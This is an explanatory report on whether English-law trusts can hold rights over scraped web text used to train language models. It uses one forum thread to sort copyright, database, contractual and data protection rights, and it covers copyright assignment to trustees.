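# Data trusts for language model training text: trustees' duties, beneficiaries' rights and the problem of scraped web pages

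## What a trust is and what a training corpus contains

In a data trust, trustees hold data, or rights over data, and must manage them for the benefit of other people or for a set purpose. Trusts come from English law, and people have used them for centuries to look after land, money and family property. Since the early 2000s, lawyers and policy researchers have proposed trusts for medical records, city sensor data and social media data. A newer candidate is the training corpus, the text that a developer (a company or group) uses to train language models. Most of that text comes from web pages, and developers asked hardly any of the writers for permission to use it. A trust might give those writers someone to act for them. Whether it can depends on old trust law and on what the corpus contains.

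### The trust in English law

A trust separates legal title to property from the right to benefit from it, called the beneficial interest. For example, a woman buying a flat sends £60,000 to her solicitor before the sale goes through, and the solicitor pays it into the firm's client account, which keeps clients' money apart from the firm's own. The account is in the firm's name, the bank takes instructions only from the firm, and the firm legally owns the balance. But the firm may not pay its rent with the money, and if it becomes insolvent its creditors cannot share the money out, because the beneficial interest still belongs to the buyer.

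The buyer has two roles here. She placed the money in trust, so she is the settlor. The firm holds it for her, so she is also the beneficiary, who can go to court to enforce the trust. The firm is the trustee. Had her mother sent the £60,000 as a gift to her, the mother would be the settlor and the daughter the beneficiary. (One combination cannot work: a sole trustee who is also the sole beneficiary would owe duties to nobody else.)

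Strictly, the firm holds the £60,000 debt that the bank owes it, not banknotes. A trustee can therefore hold a right against somebody as readily as a physical object, which is one reason lawyers are more hopeful about trusts of rights over data than about trusts of data itself.

A trustee also owes more than an ordinary party to a contract, chiefly a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which forbids conflicts of interest and unauthorised profit. Keith Porcaro (2021), in *In trust, data*, gives an American example that an English court would decide the same way. A trustee wrongly spends $10,000 of trust money on a plot of land and sells it for $15,000. The profit goes to the beneficiary even if the beneficiary suffered no harm, whereas someone suing for damages on a contract would usually have to prove a loss.

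The buyer and her solicitor created an express trust, which is a trust that someone sets up deliberately. The law also imposes constructive trusts because of what happened, regardless of what the holder intended. If the solicitor secretly takes a commission from the seller of the flat, he holds it on constructive trust for the buyer.

An express trust fails unless three things are certain, a test that lawyers trace to *Knight v Knight* (1840). Certainty of intention means that the settlor meant to place a binding duty on the trustee, not merely to express a hope. Certainty of subject matter means that a court can tell which property the trustee holds and what share of the benefit each beneficiary takes. Certainty of objects means that a court can tell who the beneficiaries are or, if the trust serves a purpose instead of people, that the law accepts the purpose, which in practice is nearly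 always charitable. The flat buyer's money easily passes the test because the firm's ledger shows whose it is and how much there is, but it would be harder to keep such a record for several trillion words of other people's writing.

### Rival meanings of "data trust"

Porcaro credits the legal scholar Lilian Edwards with coining "data trust" in 2004 for a common-law trust that would pass profits from the companies that collect data back to the people the data describe. The term has since come to cover arrangements far removed from trust law.

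The idea of a data trust reached the British government through a review of the AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. The first item in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) is a programme to develop data trusts, meaning "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" between organisations that hold data and organisations that want it for AI. For example, a hospital and a software company could reuse standard terms instead of negotiating for months. Neither would have to hold anything on behalf of anyone else, and the patients would not have to be parties to the agreement.

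In *Defining a data trust* (October 2018), the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on access to data, defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". By March 2020 the ODI had added "fiduciary" before "stewardship" because, according to Jack Hardinges in *Data trusts in 2020*, the first version had only implied a duty of loyalty. A data trust still did not have to be a legal trust. The lawyers on the ODI's first pilots had advised that data could not be trust property, and the ODI concluded that other legal forms could impose the same duties. One example in the ODI's *What is a data trust* is UK Biobank, a charitable company that looks after genetic data and samples from half a million people. SCL's *Introducing Data Trusts* (2019) points out that "steward" is not a legal term.

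The ODI's 2018 account also names the beneficiaries, who include researchers and developers who use the data and anyone who benefits from the resulting products. Under this definition, trustees could have to serve a developer that trains on the corpus, but might not have to serve a contributor (anyone who wrote text in the corpus, whether or not they agreed to its use) who gains nothing from the model.

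*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes a data trust that is a trust in the legal sense. People pool the rights that data protection law gives them over information about themselves, and trustees exercise those rights and bargain with the companies that collect the data. The trustees owe undivided loyalty to these people, who are the trust's beneficiaries.

Others use the term "data trust" even more broadly. *The new ecosystem of trust*, from the innovation foundation Nesta, applies it to a range of proposed institutions, from police data bodies to pools of household air-quality readings. Kieron O'Hara's *Data Trusts* presents a data trust as ethical, architectural and governance support for data processing that stays within existing law.

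Porcaro considers the inconsistent use of the term "data trust" harmful. He notes that some people use it for arrangements meant to encourage data sharing, and others for arrangements meant to create friction in it. He argues that people who hear the word "trust" expect somebody to owe them loyalty. Because there is no coherent body of law behind "data trust", they may expect a fiduciary relationship that does not exist, or rights and protections that they cannot get. He avoids the term even when the data would be trust property.

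Some evidence suggests that the confusion was easing. In a survey by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum, 82% of respondents agreed with the forum's proposed definition, according to GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit data trusts interim report*. But the respondents already took an interest in the subject, and some of those who disagreed asked how different places would interpret "fiduciary duties", which is very close to Porcaro's worry. A contributor who wants to sue cannot learn from specialists' broad agreement on a definition whether a duty exists. In what follows, "data trust" means a true legal trust over data or over rights in data, and looser uses are labelled.

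### From web crawl to training corpus

Scraped web text is text that software has copied from web pages, usually without anyone asking the people who wrote it. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large sample of the web about once a month and gives the archive away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected in two weeks. About a third of the page addresses were new to the archive. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, describes the three forms in which Common Crawl stores its captures: the raw response from the website, the plain text, and a file of metadata.

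Developers discard most of what a crawl collects. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, describes this process in unusual detail. The institute began with 104 crawls, which ran to the end of 2024, and cut them down as follows.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, adult sites, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
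| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

To get from the second-to-last row to the last, the builders sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, trained many small models on different blends, and used the results to decide how much to draw from each topic. They then drew more heavily on the better grades. The finished mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Web pages make up 76% of it, and most of the rest is academic papers and computer code.

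Some of these steps make contributors harder to find. When the builders found several near-identical pages, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a post that had spread to several sites may survive only as a copy from a site its author never visited. They also marked passages of 500 bytes or more (perhaps 80 words) that were repeated across pages and kept at least one occurrence of each, so a long quotation can disappear from most of the pages that carried it and remain on one more or less by accident.

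Even a corpus with a name and a published recipe can vary between uses. *SwaFlow* (2026) uses the Olmo 3 mix but leaves out the step that cuts repeated passages, which affects 14.3% of the documents. Its token count, 6.35 trillion, also differs because its software splits words differently.

Commercial developers use several times as much. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training a mid-sized model on 20.7 trillion tokens, including Common Crawl pages up to October 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and lists its contents only in broad categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents.

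### One forum thread and the rights in it

This report uses one example throughout, a public forum thread with 40 posts by 12 people. One post quotes a news article, and another names a nurse who has never posted there. The platform's terms give it a non-exclusive licence to use whatever its members write. A crawler has copied the page, and a developer has added that copy to a training corpus. At 4,000 tokens, the thread would make up about one part in eight billion of a corpus the size of DeepSeek's.

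Small as it is, several people have claims on it, and under English law those claims are of quite different kinds.

| Layer | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Each of the 12 contributors in their own posts; the newspaper or its journalist in the article | The wording, if it is original enough; never the bare facts |
| Database right | The platform, if it invested substantially in gathering, checking or presenting the posts and has the necessary link to the UK | Taking all or a substantial part of the collection |
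| Data protection rights | The nurse, and any contributor whom someone could identify | Information about that person, whoever wrote it |
| Site terms | The platform and its members, as parties to a contract | What each has promised the other |
| The copies | Common Crawl, the corpus builder, the developer | The files on their own machines |

Copyright probably protects a careful paragraph of advice but not a post that says "thanks, that worked". Because the platform's licence is non-exclusive, each contributor still owns what they wrote and may license it to someone else, but no contributor can license the whole thread. Whether a developer needs a licence from anyone depends on the country. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes the European Union and Japan as permitting training on copyright works under certain restrictions, and American law as more ambiguous.

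The quotation belongs to people who had no part in the thread. News publishers have been fighting over this kind of text. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* relays a November 2025 investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found millions of articles in the archive that readers normally have to pay for. Common Crawl called the magazine's claims false and misleading. Who is right hardly matters for the forum thread, because even if a newspaper blocks every crawler from its own site, its paragraph can still end up in a corpus when a reader pastes it into a public page.

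The site terms bind the platform and its members. It is much less clear whether they also bind the operator of a crawler, who never clicked to accept them. The platform controls robots.txt, the file of instructions used in practice to keep crawlers out, and the 12 contributors cannot edit it. Any database right in the forum would also belong to the platform. One thread is probably too small a part of the forum for copying it to infringe that right, but crawling the whole forum might.

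The nurse named in the thread wrote none of it, so she has no copyright in it, and she never accepted the platform's terms. She does have data protection rights, which are statutory rights over information about her, such as access and erasure. She may want the thread deleted, while the contributors might want payment for it. Filters for personal information may not help her. Olmo 3 describes one, run over academic PDFs, that checked whether a document was of a type meant for the public. A public forum thread would pass that test even if it named her, though a bank statement would not.

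Lastly, the copies carry their own licences, which can appear to grant more than they do. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another corpus made from Common Crawl, relies on the archive's terms of use, under which anyone may use the data for any purpose, including a commercial one. FineWeb and FineWeb2, two popular ready-made corpora, come under the Open Data Commons Attribution licence, as *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) notes. That licence covers rights in the database as a whole and does not affect rights in the individual contents. Common Crawl can give away its own claims to the archive, but not the contributors' copyright or the nurse's right to erasure. Control of one copy also does not extend to later copies. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received, but if it deleted the thread, the developer's file would not change.

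## What a trust can hold: information, copies and rights

The ODI's view that data cannot be trust property comes from *Data trusts: legal and governance considerations* (2019), a legal report on its three pilots by Chris Reed of Queen Mary University of London and two law firms, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons. They concluded that data "is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense" in any legal system that has trusts. *Structure of a data trust*, a guide by the law firm Mills & Reeve, states the same point as current law. If this is right, nobody can create a true trust over the data in a training corpus, even if the contributors consent.

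### The argument against holding data on trust

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A trust needs property, because a trustee who holds nothing has nothing to manage for anyone.
2. Data is not property.
3. So nobody can hold data on trust.

Few lawyers would dispute the first premise. Porcaro starts his account of trusts from it, and it underlies the rule that a trust's subject matter must be certain. For the second, Reed and his co-authors cited *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a criminal case. A student obtained the proof of an examination paper, intending to read it and put it back, so prosecutors charged him with stealing the confidential information on it rather than the paper itself. The court held that confidential information was not "intangible property" under the Theft Act 1968, so he had not stolen it.

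Delacroix and Lawrence mention a later civil case, *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014). A magazine publisher had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber database. In a dispute over unpaid invoices, Your Response refused to release the database until the publisher paid, much as a garage may keep a car until the owner pays for repairs. The Court of Appeal ruled that the company had no right to do this, because nobody can possess a database as a garage possesses a car. Lord Justice Floyd distinguished information from the physical medium that records it and the rights it gives rise to. He said the law treats the medium and the rights as property but has never treated the information itself that way.

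An older case, *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), comes closer to trusts. A solicitor acting for a family trust learned much about a company in which the trust owned shares, then bought shares for himself and made a profit. The judges had to consider whether the knowledge belonged to the trust. Lau, Penner and Wong (2019), in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*, quote Lord Upjohn's answer that "in general, information is not property at all." He added that it is normally open to anyone with eyes to read and ears to hear. Lord Upjohn was in the minority on the outcome, and two judges in the majority, Lords Hodson and Guest, thought that information could be trust property. But later courts have sided with Lord Upjohn on this point.

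The second premise is therefore true if "data" means information. A trustee cannot hold the advice in the forum thread or a fact such as the boiling point of water.

### Why a right is enough

Delacroix and Lawrence accept most of this but deny that it settles anything. They consider three things Reed and his co-authors could have meant by saying that data is not property. The first is that data is intangible, but so are bank balances, which trustees hold every day. The second is that data is easy to copy, so one person's use does not exclude another's. The same is true of a novel or an invention, yet trustees commonly hold copyrights and patents. The third is that data does not give rise to property rights, which Delacroix and Lawrence think is the likeliest meaning because Reed and his co-authors rely on *Oxford v Moss*. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trust does not need the kind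 of property that the case was about.

A trustee of land holds a title, which is a right to the land rather than the land itself, and owes the beneficiary duties about how to use that right. On this view, the subject matter of every trust is a right, so the question about a training corpus is which rights exist in it and who has them. Delacroix and Lawrence think treating people as owners of their data is a poor answer to the problem. They compare a person's interest in personal data to a riverside landowner's interest in the water, which neighbours upstream and downstream share.

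Ben McFarlane, a property law specialist, developed the reply in *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). He argues that "property" means different things in different legal contexts, so a court that refuses to recognise something as property for one purpose has not decided whether it is property for another. Two cases about contractual rights illustrate this.

In *OBG v Allan* (2007), receivers took over a company's business although their appointment was invalid. They settled the company's contractual claims in good faith. The company said they had settled for too little and sued them for conversion, the wrong of dealing with someone else's property as if it were one's own. Conversion is a strict wrong, so an honest mistake is no defence. A majority of the House of Lords refused to extend it to contractual rights, which therefore do not count as property for the purposes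 of conversion.

The other case arose from the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Mr Justice Briggs observed that nobody doubts a client's beneficial interest in a solicitor's client account, although the account consists entirely of the solicitor's personal rights against the bank where it is held. The debt that the firm holds for the flat buyer is the same kind of contractual right for which the claim failed in *OBG v Allan*. If a trust needed property in the *OBG* sense, every solicitor's client account in England would fail as a trust.

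McFarlane also explains why the law should draw the line in different places. Strict liability restricts the freedom of strangers, who may not know they are interfering with anything, so courts have reason to keep it narrow. A trust mainly puts duties on the trustee, who already holds the right. McFarlane says that when English courts decide what someone can hold on trust, they mainly require the trustee to have a specific right, and the beneficiary then has a right against that right.

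This defeats the 2019 argument as an objection to data trusts in general. *Oxford v Moss* was about theft and *Your Response* was about physical possession, so neither court had to decide what a trustee can hold. But trustees get only the rights that somebody already has, which is less than the name "data trust" seems to offer. The reply therefore gives them no rights over text in which nobody has any.

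### Rights that nobody can transfer

The basic principle, according to Lau and colleagues, is that a trustee can hold any right with economic value. The exceptions are rights too personal to separate from their owner, such as the right to vote or to choose whom to marry. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a Canadian case in which a court found a licence to practise dentistry too closely tied to the dentist.

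A ban on transfer does not necessarily rule out a trust. In the leading case, *Don King Productions v Warren*, two boxing promoters had formed a partnership, and Frank Warren had agreed to hold his contracts with boxers for its benefit. Some of the contracts were not transferable, but the Court of Appeal held that Warren could still be a trustee of them. He could keep them in his own name and owe the partnership duties about what he did with them. In *Barbados Trust v Bank of Zambia* (2007), the same court accepted that a company could declare a trust over a debt it could not assign.

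If the forum's terms give each member a claim against the platform, such as a promise to delete posts on request, but forbid members to transfer it, *Don King* suggests that a member could still hold that claim on trust for all 12 contributors. Lau and colleagues are unconvinced by the reasoning in the case and think the court could have reached a simpler result by finding a trust only over the money that the contracts earned. They also see a practical flaw, because only the first owner of a non-transferable right can hold it as trustee. Replacing an unfit or dead trustee therefore requires a second trustee to manage the right while the first keeps it in name.

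That flaw is serious for a corpus because contributors could not pool untransferable rights with one independent trustee. Twelve contributors would create twelve trusts, each with its own trustee, and someone would still have to coordinate them.

### Files, disks and access

When a crawler visits the forum, the platform transfers nothing to it. Lau and colleagues, drawing on work by the lawyers Johan David Michels and Christopher Millard, explain that "sending" a file means sending another computer the instructions for building a copy, while the original stays where it was. They compare this to a man photographing a woman in a public park. By going there she gave him the opportunity, but she transferred nothing to him, and he needed no licence from her.

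Michels and Millard divide a digital file into three layers, and the law treats each differently. The hardware layer is the ones and zeros on a disk or server. The disk's owner can sue anyone who takes or damages it, and can transfer it to a trustee. The content layer is the information in the file, which copyright or a duty of confidence may protect wherever it appears. The virtual layer, between the other two, is where a user opens, searches and edits the file. Lau and colleagues find almost no private rights in this layer. Hacking is a crime, but the owner has no remedy in property law if they forget the password or the disk fails.

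A corpus builder could therefore put the disks that hold its corpus into a trust. The trustees would decide who could use those disks and on what terms, which might matter a great deal for a carefully prepared corpus that nobody else has. But they would have no control over copies held by Common Crawl or anyone else. Owning a disk does not include permission to copy its contents, so the trustees would still need a licence or a legal exception for any act that copyright restricts.

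A contractual right of access is more flexible than a disk. Lau and colleagues imagine a phone company with records of where its customers go and a transport operator with records of how people use its trains. Both sets of records change constantly, so a copy would be of little use to the trustee. Instead, each company signs a contract that lets the trustee draw on its live records, and the trustee holds the two access rights for both companies. The trustee can then give analysts access on agreed terms. McFarlane likewise sees no difficulty in a trust over a contractual right to use a database.

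The forum platform could make the same arrangement if its licence from members allows it to pass on their posts. It could promise trustees a continuing feed of new threads, and the trustees could supply it to developers who accept their conditions. This would be a true trust holding a valuable right. Its influence over developers would depend on the feed being better than what a crawler can collect from the public pages for free.

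### The freedom to read a public page

Lawyers often use "right" for both claims and liberties. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld used the word only for a claim that somebody else has a duty to satisfy, such as the firm's claim to be paid by the bank. A liberty is the absence of a duty not to do something. In McFarlane's example, he is at liberty to walk down the street because he owes nobody a duty to stay away.

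McFarlane and Robert Stevens have suggested that nobody can hold a bare liberty on trust. Unlike a claim, a liberty alone doesn't entitle the trustee to demand anything from anyone and pass the benefit on.

The operator of a crawler is in much the same position as the man walking down the street. Simply viewing a public web page does not require a copyright licence. The UK Supreme Court took that view in 2013, in a case about the media-monitoring company Meltwater, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed a year later. Suppose the operator announced that it held its freedom to read the forum on trust for the 12 contributors. They would gain nothing, because they can already read the forum and every other crawler could still read it.

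Keeping a copy is a different act from reading, and it may infringe the contributors' copyright. If it does, the operator had a duty not to make the copy; if an exception allows it, such as the English one for non-commercial research, the operator has another liberty. In both cases, the only asset the operator can put in trust is the disk with the copy on it. Whether the law might impose a trust on someone who copied without permission is a separate question. The operator could, however, promise to use its freedom only in certain ways, for instance by deleting threads when trustees ask. That promise would create a claim against the operator, which the trustees could hold.

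Two scholars suggested the liberty limit, but no court has laid it down as a rule, and some decisions are hard to reconcile with it. In *Swift v Dairywise* (2000), a judge accepted a trust over a farmer's milk quota, which was in substance freedom to sell milk without paying a levy. In *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), another judge described a carbon emissions allowance as at most a permission, or an exemption from a fine, and still treated it as property. But quotas and allowances were scarce, officials recorded who had them, and buyers would pay for them because other people lacked them. The freedom to read a public forum has none of those features, so even a court that rejected the limit would probably find that this freedom gives a trustee nothing to hold.

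Permissions to copy are harder to classify. The platform's non-exclusive licence looks like a liberty, because it lifts a duty that the platform would otherwise owe its members. If the members have also promised by contract not to withdraw the licence, the platform has a claim against them, and a trustee could hold that claim. The public licences on ready-made corpora offer trustees less, because anyone can get the same permission by accepting the same terms.

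### What the 2025 Act changed

English law has traditionally divided personal property, roughly everything except land, into two categories. Things in possession are objects such as gold bars. Things in action are rights that the owner can enforce only by going to court, such as debts. A bitcoin fits neither description well, and judges in some old cases said that there was no third category.

Parliament dealt with that difficulty in section 1 of the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A thing, digital or otherwise, can now be the object of personal property rights even if it falls into neither category. The Act removes only that objection and does not list which digital things are property. The UK government's factsheet on the *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill* explains that courts will apply the ordinary tests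 for property to each kind of asset. The factsheet singles out crypto-tokens because, unlike other data, they cannot be duplicated.

The Law Commission, the official body that drafted the reform, did not expect it to cover information. Pinsent Masons' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* summarises its reasons. The Commission considered "pure information" neither rivalrous nor independent. Something is rivalrous if one person's use necessarily interferes with other people's, and independent if it exists and is usable whether or not the law recognises any claims to it. The Commission expected most digital files and records to fall outside the reform for the same reasons. A tip in the forum thread can help a thousand readers at once, and copying the thread into a corpus leaves the original in place.

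A recent criminal case shows where courts may draw the line between property and pure information. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *R v Lakeman* (2026), prosecutors allege that an employee of a games company took virtual gold from players' accounts and that buyers paid an estimated £543,123 for it. The trial judge ruled that the gold was not property. TechnoLlama's *If Runescape gold is property* reports that the judge thought the supply was infinite and the gold was more like the information in *Oxford v Moss*. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it distinguished the gold from pure information because a player controls the gold through an account and loses the use of it when somebody else takes it.

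Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026) adds that the court thought the gold was rivalrous and likely to meet the civil tests for property too, although it did not need to decide that. The defendant applied to the Supreme Court in March 2026. If the ruling stands, it helps people who own game gold, some of which the Law Commission had expected to fall outside the new category. It does little for the forum's contributors because, unlike a player whose gold disappears, a contributor still has the post after it enters a corpus, just as the university in *Oxford v Moss* still had its examination paper.

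Even for the assets it covers, the Act does not define the "thing" that somebody owns or what rights the owner has, as McCay (2026) observes in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation*. This does not affect the rights that matter most for training text, because copyright, debts and contractual claims were property before the Act and trustees already held them.

### American doubts and a theory of data property

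American scholars disagree about whether data can be trust property. Marinotti, in *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*, argues that American trust law does not allow a general data trust, partly because people use "data" for different things, including personal information, digital files, trade secrets and AI-generated content. Each needs its own analysis before it can be treated as trust property. He adds that if a data trust would need new legislation, its supporters should compare it with the other schemes that legislation could create. His objection is much stronger against a trust deed that describes its property only as "the data" than against an English trust that lists particular copyrights and contractual claims.

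In *Data Property* (2023), James Grimmelmann and Christina Mulligan propose that a person who controls at least one copy of some data possesses that data, and should be able to sue someone who interferes with that possession, for example by deleting the copy. They want the law to protect the data as well as the disk that stores it, since the data is usually what the owner cares about. They do not propose a new intellectual property right against copying.

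Applied to the forum thread, their theory would mostly benefit the wrong people, because the platform, Common Crawl, the corpus builder and the developer each control a copy and so would each possess the data. A contributor who posted to the site and kept no copy might possess nothing. Trustees could use data property to protect a corpus from sabotage, but not to object to the scraping of the thread. *Data Objects* (2024), a paper from the National University of Singapore's law faculty, rejects both American data property and attempts to attach ownership to one layer of a digital file, arguing that they rest on a misunderstanding of how computers work.

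### The forum thread, sorted

Data protection rights are the most important of the disputed items. McFarlane thinks they can be trust property because they correspond to duties that companies owe, but he calls it "a big 'if'" whether the people who hold them can transfer them to a trustee. The table applies English law to the whole thread.

| Part of the thread | Who has it now | Can trustees hold it? | What they would get |
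|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the original posts | Each contributor | Yes | Power to license or object to copying of those posts |
| Copyright in the quoted article | The newspaper or its journalist | Yes, but the contributors cannot supply it | The same power over the quotation |
| Database right in the forum, if it exists | The platform | Yes | A claim against anyone who takes a substantial part |
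| Contractual claims under the site terms | The platform and its members | Yes, though a ban on transfer limits who can be trustee | Whatever the other party promised |
| A contractual right of access to the forum's database | Nobody, until the platform grants one | Yes | A supply of text that trustees can offer on conditions |
| Disks that hold a copy | Common Crawl, the corpus builder, the developer | Yes | Control of that copy only |
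| Data protection rights | The nurse and any identifiable contributor | Disputed | Access to, or erasure of, information about that person |
| The platform's licence to use posts | The platform | Disputed | Perhaps only the members' promise not to withdraw it |
| The file, apart from the disk | Whoever controls the copy | Disputed, probably not | At most, protection against loss or interference |
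| Facts and advice in the posts | Nobody | No | Nothing |
| Wording too slight for copyright | Nobody | No | Nothing |
| Freedom to read the public page | Everybody | Almost certainly not | Nothing |

A deed that placed "the thread" in trust might fail for uncertainty, because a court would have to guess which of these rows the settlor meant. Listing the copyright in posts 4, 9 and 31 would avoid that problem, but the trust would cover only those three posts, and a developer could leave them out of its corpus and train on the other 37.

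## How contributors can place their rights in a trust

Developers would find it harder to train without the text in a trust that covered thousands of threads, but thousands of people would first have to join it. Delacroix and Lawrence set out the best-known plan for how people could join. They wrote it for personal data such as medical records and social media feeds, and some of it suits a training corpus badly.

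### The bottom-up proposal

People give away data in small amounts. One supermarket receipt reveals very little, but several years of receipts show what a household eats and perhaps who in it is ill. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Britain kept a version of after leaving, gives people rights against the organisations that hold such data. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that these rights take time and knowledge to use and achieve little when people use them alone. They cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received a request for access, though the right had existed for more than fifteen years.

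Delacroix and Lawrence therefore want people to pool these rights under an independent trustee, with contributors usually acting as both settlors and beneficiaries, like the flat buyer. They reject Edwards's earlier proposal to treat the company that collects the data as the trustee, because a company that profits from people's data cannot give them undivided loyalty. They cite as a precedent the freehold land societies of nineteenth-century Britain, which helped members acquire the land they needed to vote.

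There would be many trusts, each with its own terms. One might open its members' data to medical researchers, another might seek the highest price, and people could switch when their views changed. Instead of accepting a website's terms, a user would tell the site which trust they belonged to. A trust could exercise its members' rights without storing their data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this choice of trusts as a way for a group to make decisions and settle disputes, which individual consent to a platform's terms cannot provide.

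Delacroix and Lawrence say the plan can work only if new trusts are easy to set up and data is secure, portable and erasable. Portability and erasure give trustees bargaining power, because if they disapprove of what a company does, they can have their members' data erased there and take it to a competitor. That threat works against a social network, which needs its members to keep coming back. It is much weaker against a developer that has copied the forum thread and may never need those 12 people again, particularly if it has already trained a model on the text.

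The authors also worry that only people who already understand the risks would join, and they cautiously suggest default enrolment as one answer. Leaving could be difficult too, because much data relates to several people. According to *Data Trusts*, the note of a 2019 workshop that they helped to organise in Cambridge, participants asked whether joining more than one trust would defeat the purpose. This problem hardly arises with copyright, because a contributor who has transferred the copyright in a post to one trust cannot transfer it to a second.

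### Delacroix on generative AI

Delacroix, in *Data Rivers*, applies the idea to tools such as GPT-4, which developers built from scraped text. She regards new intellectual property "fences" around the web as an existential threat to such tools, and thinks that restricting public access to the tools may be a greater threat. She argues that regulators hear the developers' concerns, but the public has no reliable way to influence how the law balances rights and responsibilities. She wants bottom-up institutions to provide one. Trustees who shared her view might supply text to developers in return for keeping a model open to the public.

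Her more recent work puts more weight on bargaining. *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* (Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, 2026) argues that individual opt-outs cannot correct the imbalance between creators and developers. A writer would have to find every page that carries their work, learn how each site handles opt-outs and pay to enforce them. The paper recommends that the UK government help creators bargain collectively, perhaps by piloting data trusts or co-operatives in particular sectors, and that it clarify the law on data rights. The 2019 proposal had already identified the need for legal change, so that part of the plan has apparently progressed little in seven years.

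Proposals for bargaining with AI companies mostly concern professionals. In King's College London's *Centre for Data Futures publishes policy recommendations to protect creative sector* (2026), Delacroix speaks of artists, coders and journalists. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Vincent, Prewitt and Li likewise want journalists, researchers and creative professionals to be able to appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies. These people earn a living from their work, so they have a reason to fill in forms. Someone who once gave advice on a forum has much less reason, although Aplin and colleagues do ask for access for creators whom no institution represents.

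### Transferring copyright

Copyright is the easiest of a contributor's rights to put in trust. Under Chapter V of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an owner can assign (transfer) it in writing signed by the owner or someone acting for them. A web form may be enough. In *Bassano v Toft* (2014), the High Court accepted a click on an "I Accept" button as a signature on a loan agreement. The trustees would still need to be able to prove who had clicked.

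Under the Act, a contributor can choose to assign only some of her exclusive rights, or to assign them for only part of the copyright's life, so she could give the trustees the right to control copying for ten years and keep the rest. It is less clear whether she could assign control over copying for training alone, because the Act divides copyright by type of act, and copying may count as a single type whatever its purpose.

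An exclusive licence avoids that doubt. It must also be in writing and signed, and it allows only the licensee to use the work in the agreed way, excluding even the owner. The contributor would remain the owner, and the trustees would hold the licence on trust. She could still post her advice wherever she liked, whereas after a full assignment she would need the trustees' permission.

She can also assign the copyright in posts that she has not written yet. If the agreement is properly drafted, the copyright in each post passes to the trustees as soon as she writes it, so she doesn't have to sign a new form for each one. But she cannot assign her moral rights, such as the right to object to derogatory treatment of her work.

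Contributors can switch between trusts if the trust documents allow it. New Law Journal's *Trade marks and copyright* (2010) reports *Crosstown Music v Rive Droite*, in which the Court of Appeal held that an assignment of copyright need not be absolute. The songwriters had assigned their songs on terms that returned the copyright to them if the publisher broke the agreement and did not fix the breach. A data trust could use a similar clause to return copyright to any contributor who gave notice. However, a developer cannot easily retrain a model each time somebody leaves, so it would want its licence to survive a contributor's departure, and trustees have less to sell the more completely contributors can take back their rights.

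### When the transfer fails

Suppose a contributor telephones the trustees and says, "Have all my posts." His rights in the posts do not pass to them at law, because he has signed nothing. Equity, the body of law from which trusts come, will not usually complete the transfer either. The leading case is *Milroy v Lord* (1862). Thomas Medley signed a deed meant to transfer 50 bank shares to Samuel Lord, to hold on trust for Medley's niece. Only an entry in the bank's books could transfer the shares, and nobody made one before Medley died.

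The court held that there was no trust. Medley could have given the shares to his niece, transferred them to a trustee or declared himself trustee of them. He tried to transfer them to a trustee, and the court refused to save the failed transfer by treating it as a declaration that he was trustee himself. Courts of equity generally will not complete an imperfect gift.

Later courts relaxed the rule. In *Re Rose* (1952), the Court of Appeal upheld a gift of shares because the giver had done everything he had to do himself, and only the company's registration of the transfer remained. The caller cannot rely on that exception, because English copyright has no register and the only missing step is his own signature.

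A contributor who has not signed an assignment would be better placed if the trustees had promised something in return, such as a share of the licence fees. Equity can treat an agreement to transfer copyright for value as giving the buyer the beneficial interest before anyone signs an assignment. A sensible trust would therefore exchange promises with its contributors instead of relying on gifts. It would also get a signed assignment, because somebody with only an equitable interest in a copyright normally has to bring the legal owner into any claim for damages.

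### Other people's rights

Contributors cannot give trustees rights they do not have, a principle known as *nemo dat quod non habet*. The news article quoted in the forum thread is one example. In a less obvious case, a poster answers questions about boilers as part of her job with the manufacturer. Unless she and the manufacturer have agreed otherwise, the manufacturer owns the copyright in those answers, even if she believes they are hers.

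Delacroix and Lawrence would make trustees check that whatever people bring to a trust is "genuinely theirs to give". That may be manageable for a medical record, but for a forum it could mean asking thousands of people whether they wrote each of their posts alone and whether they were at work at the time. Many of them have forgotten writing the posts.

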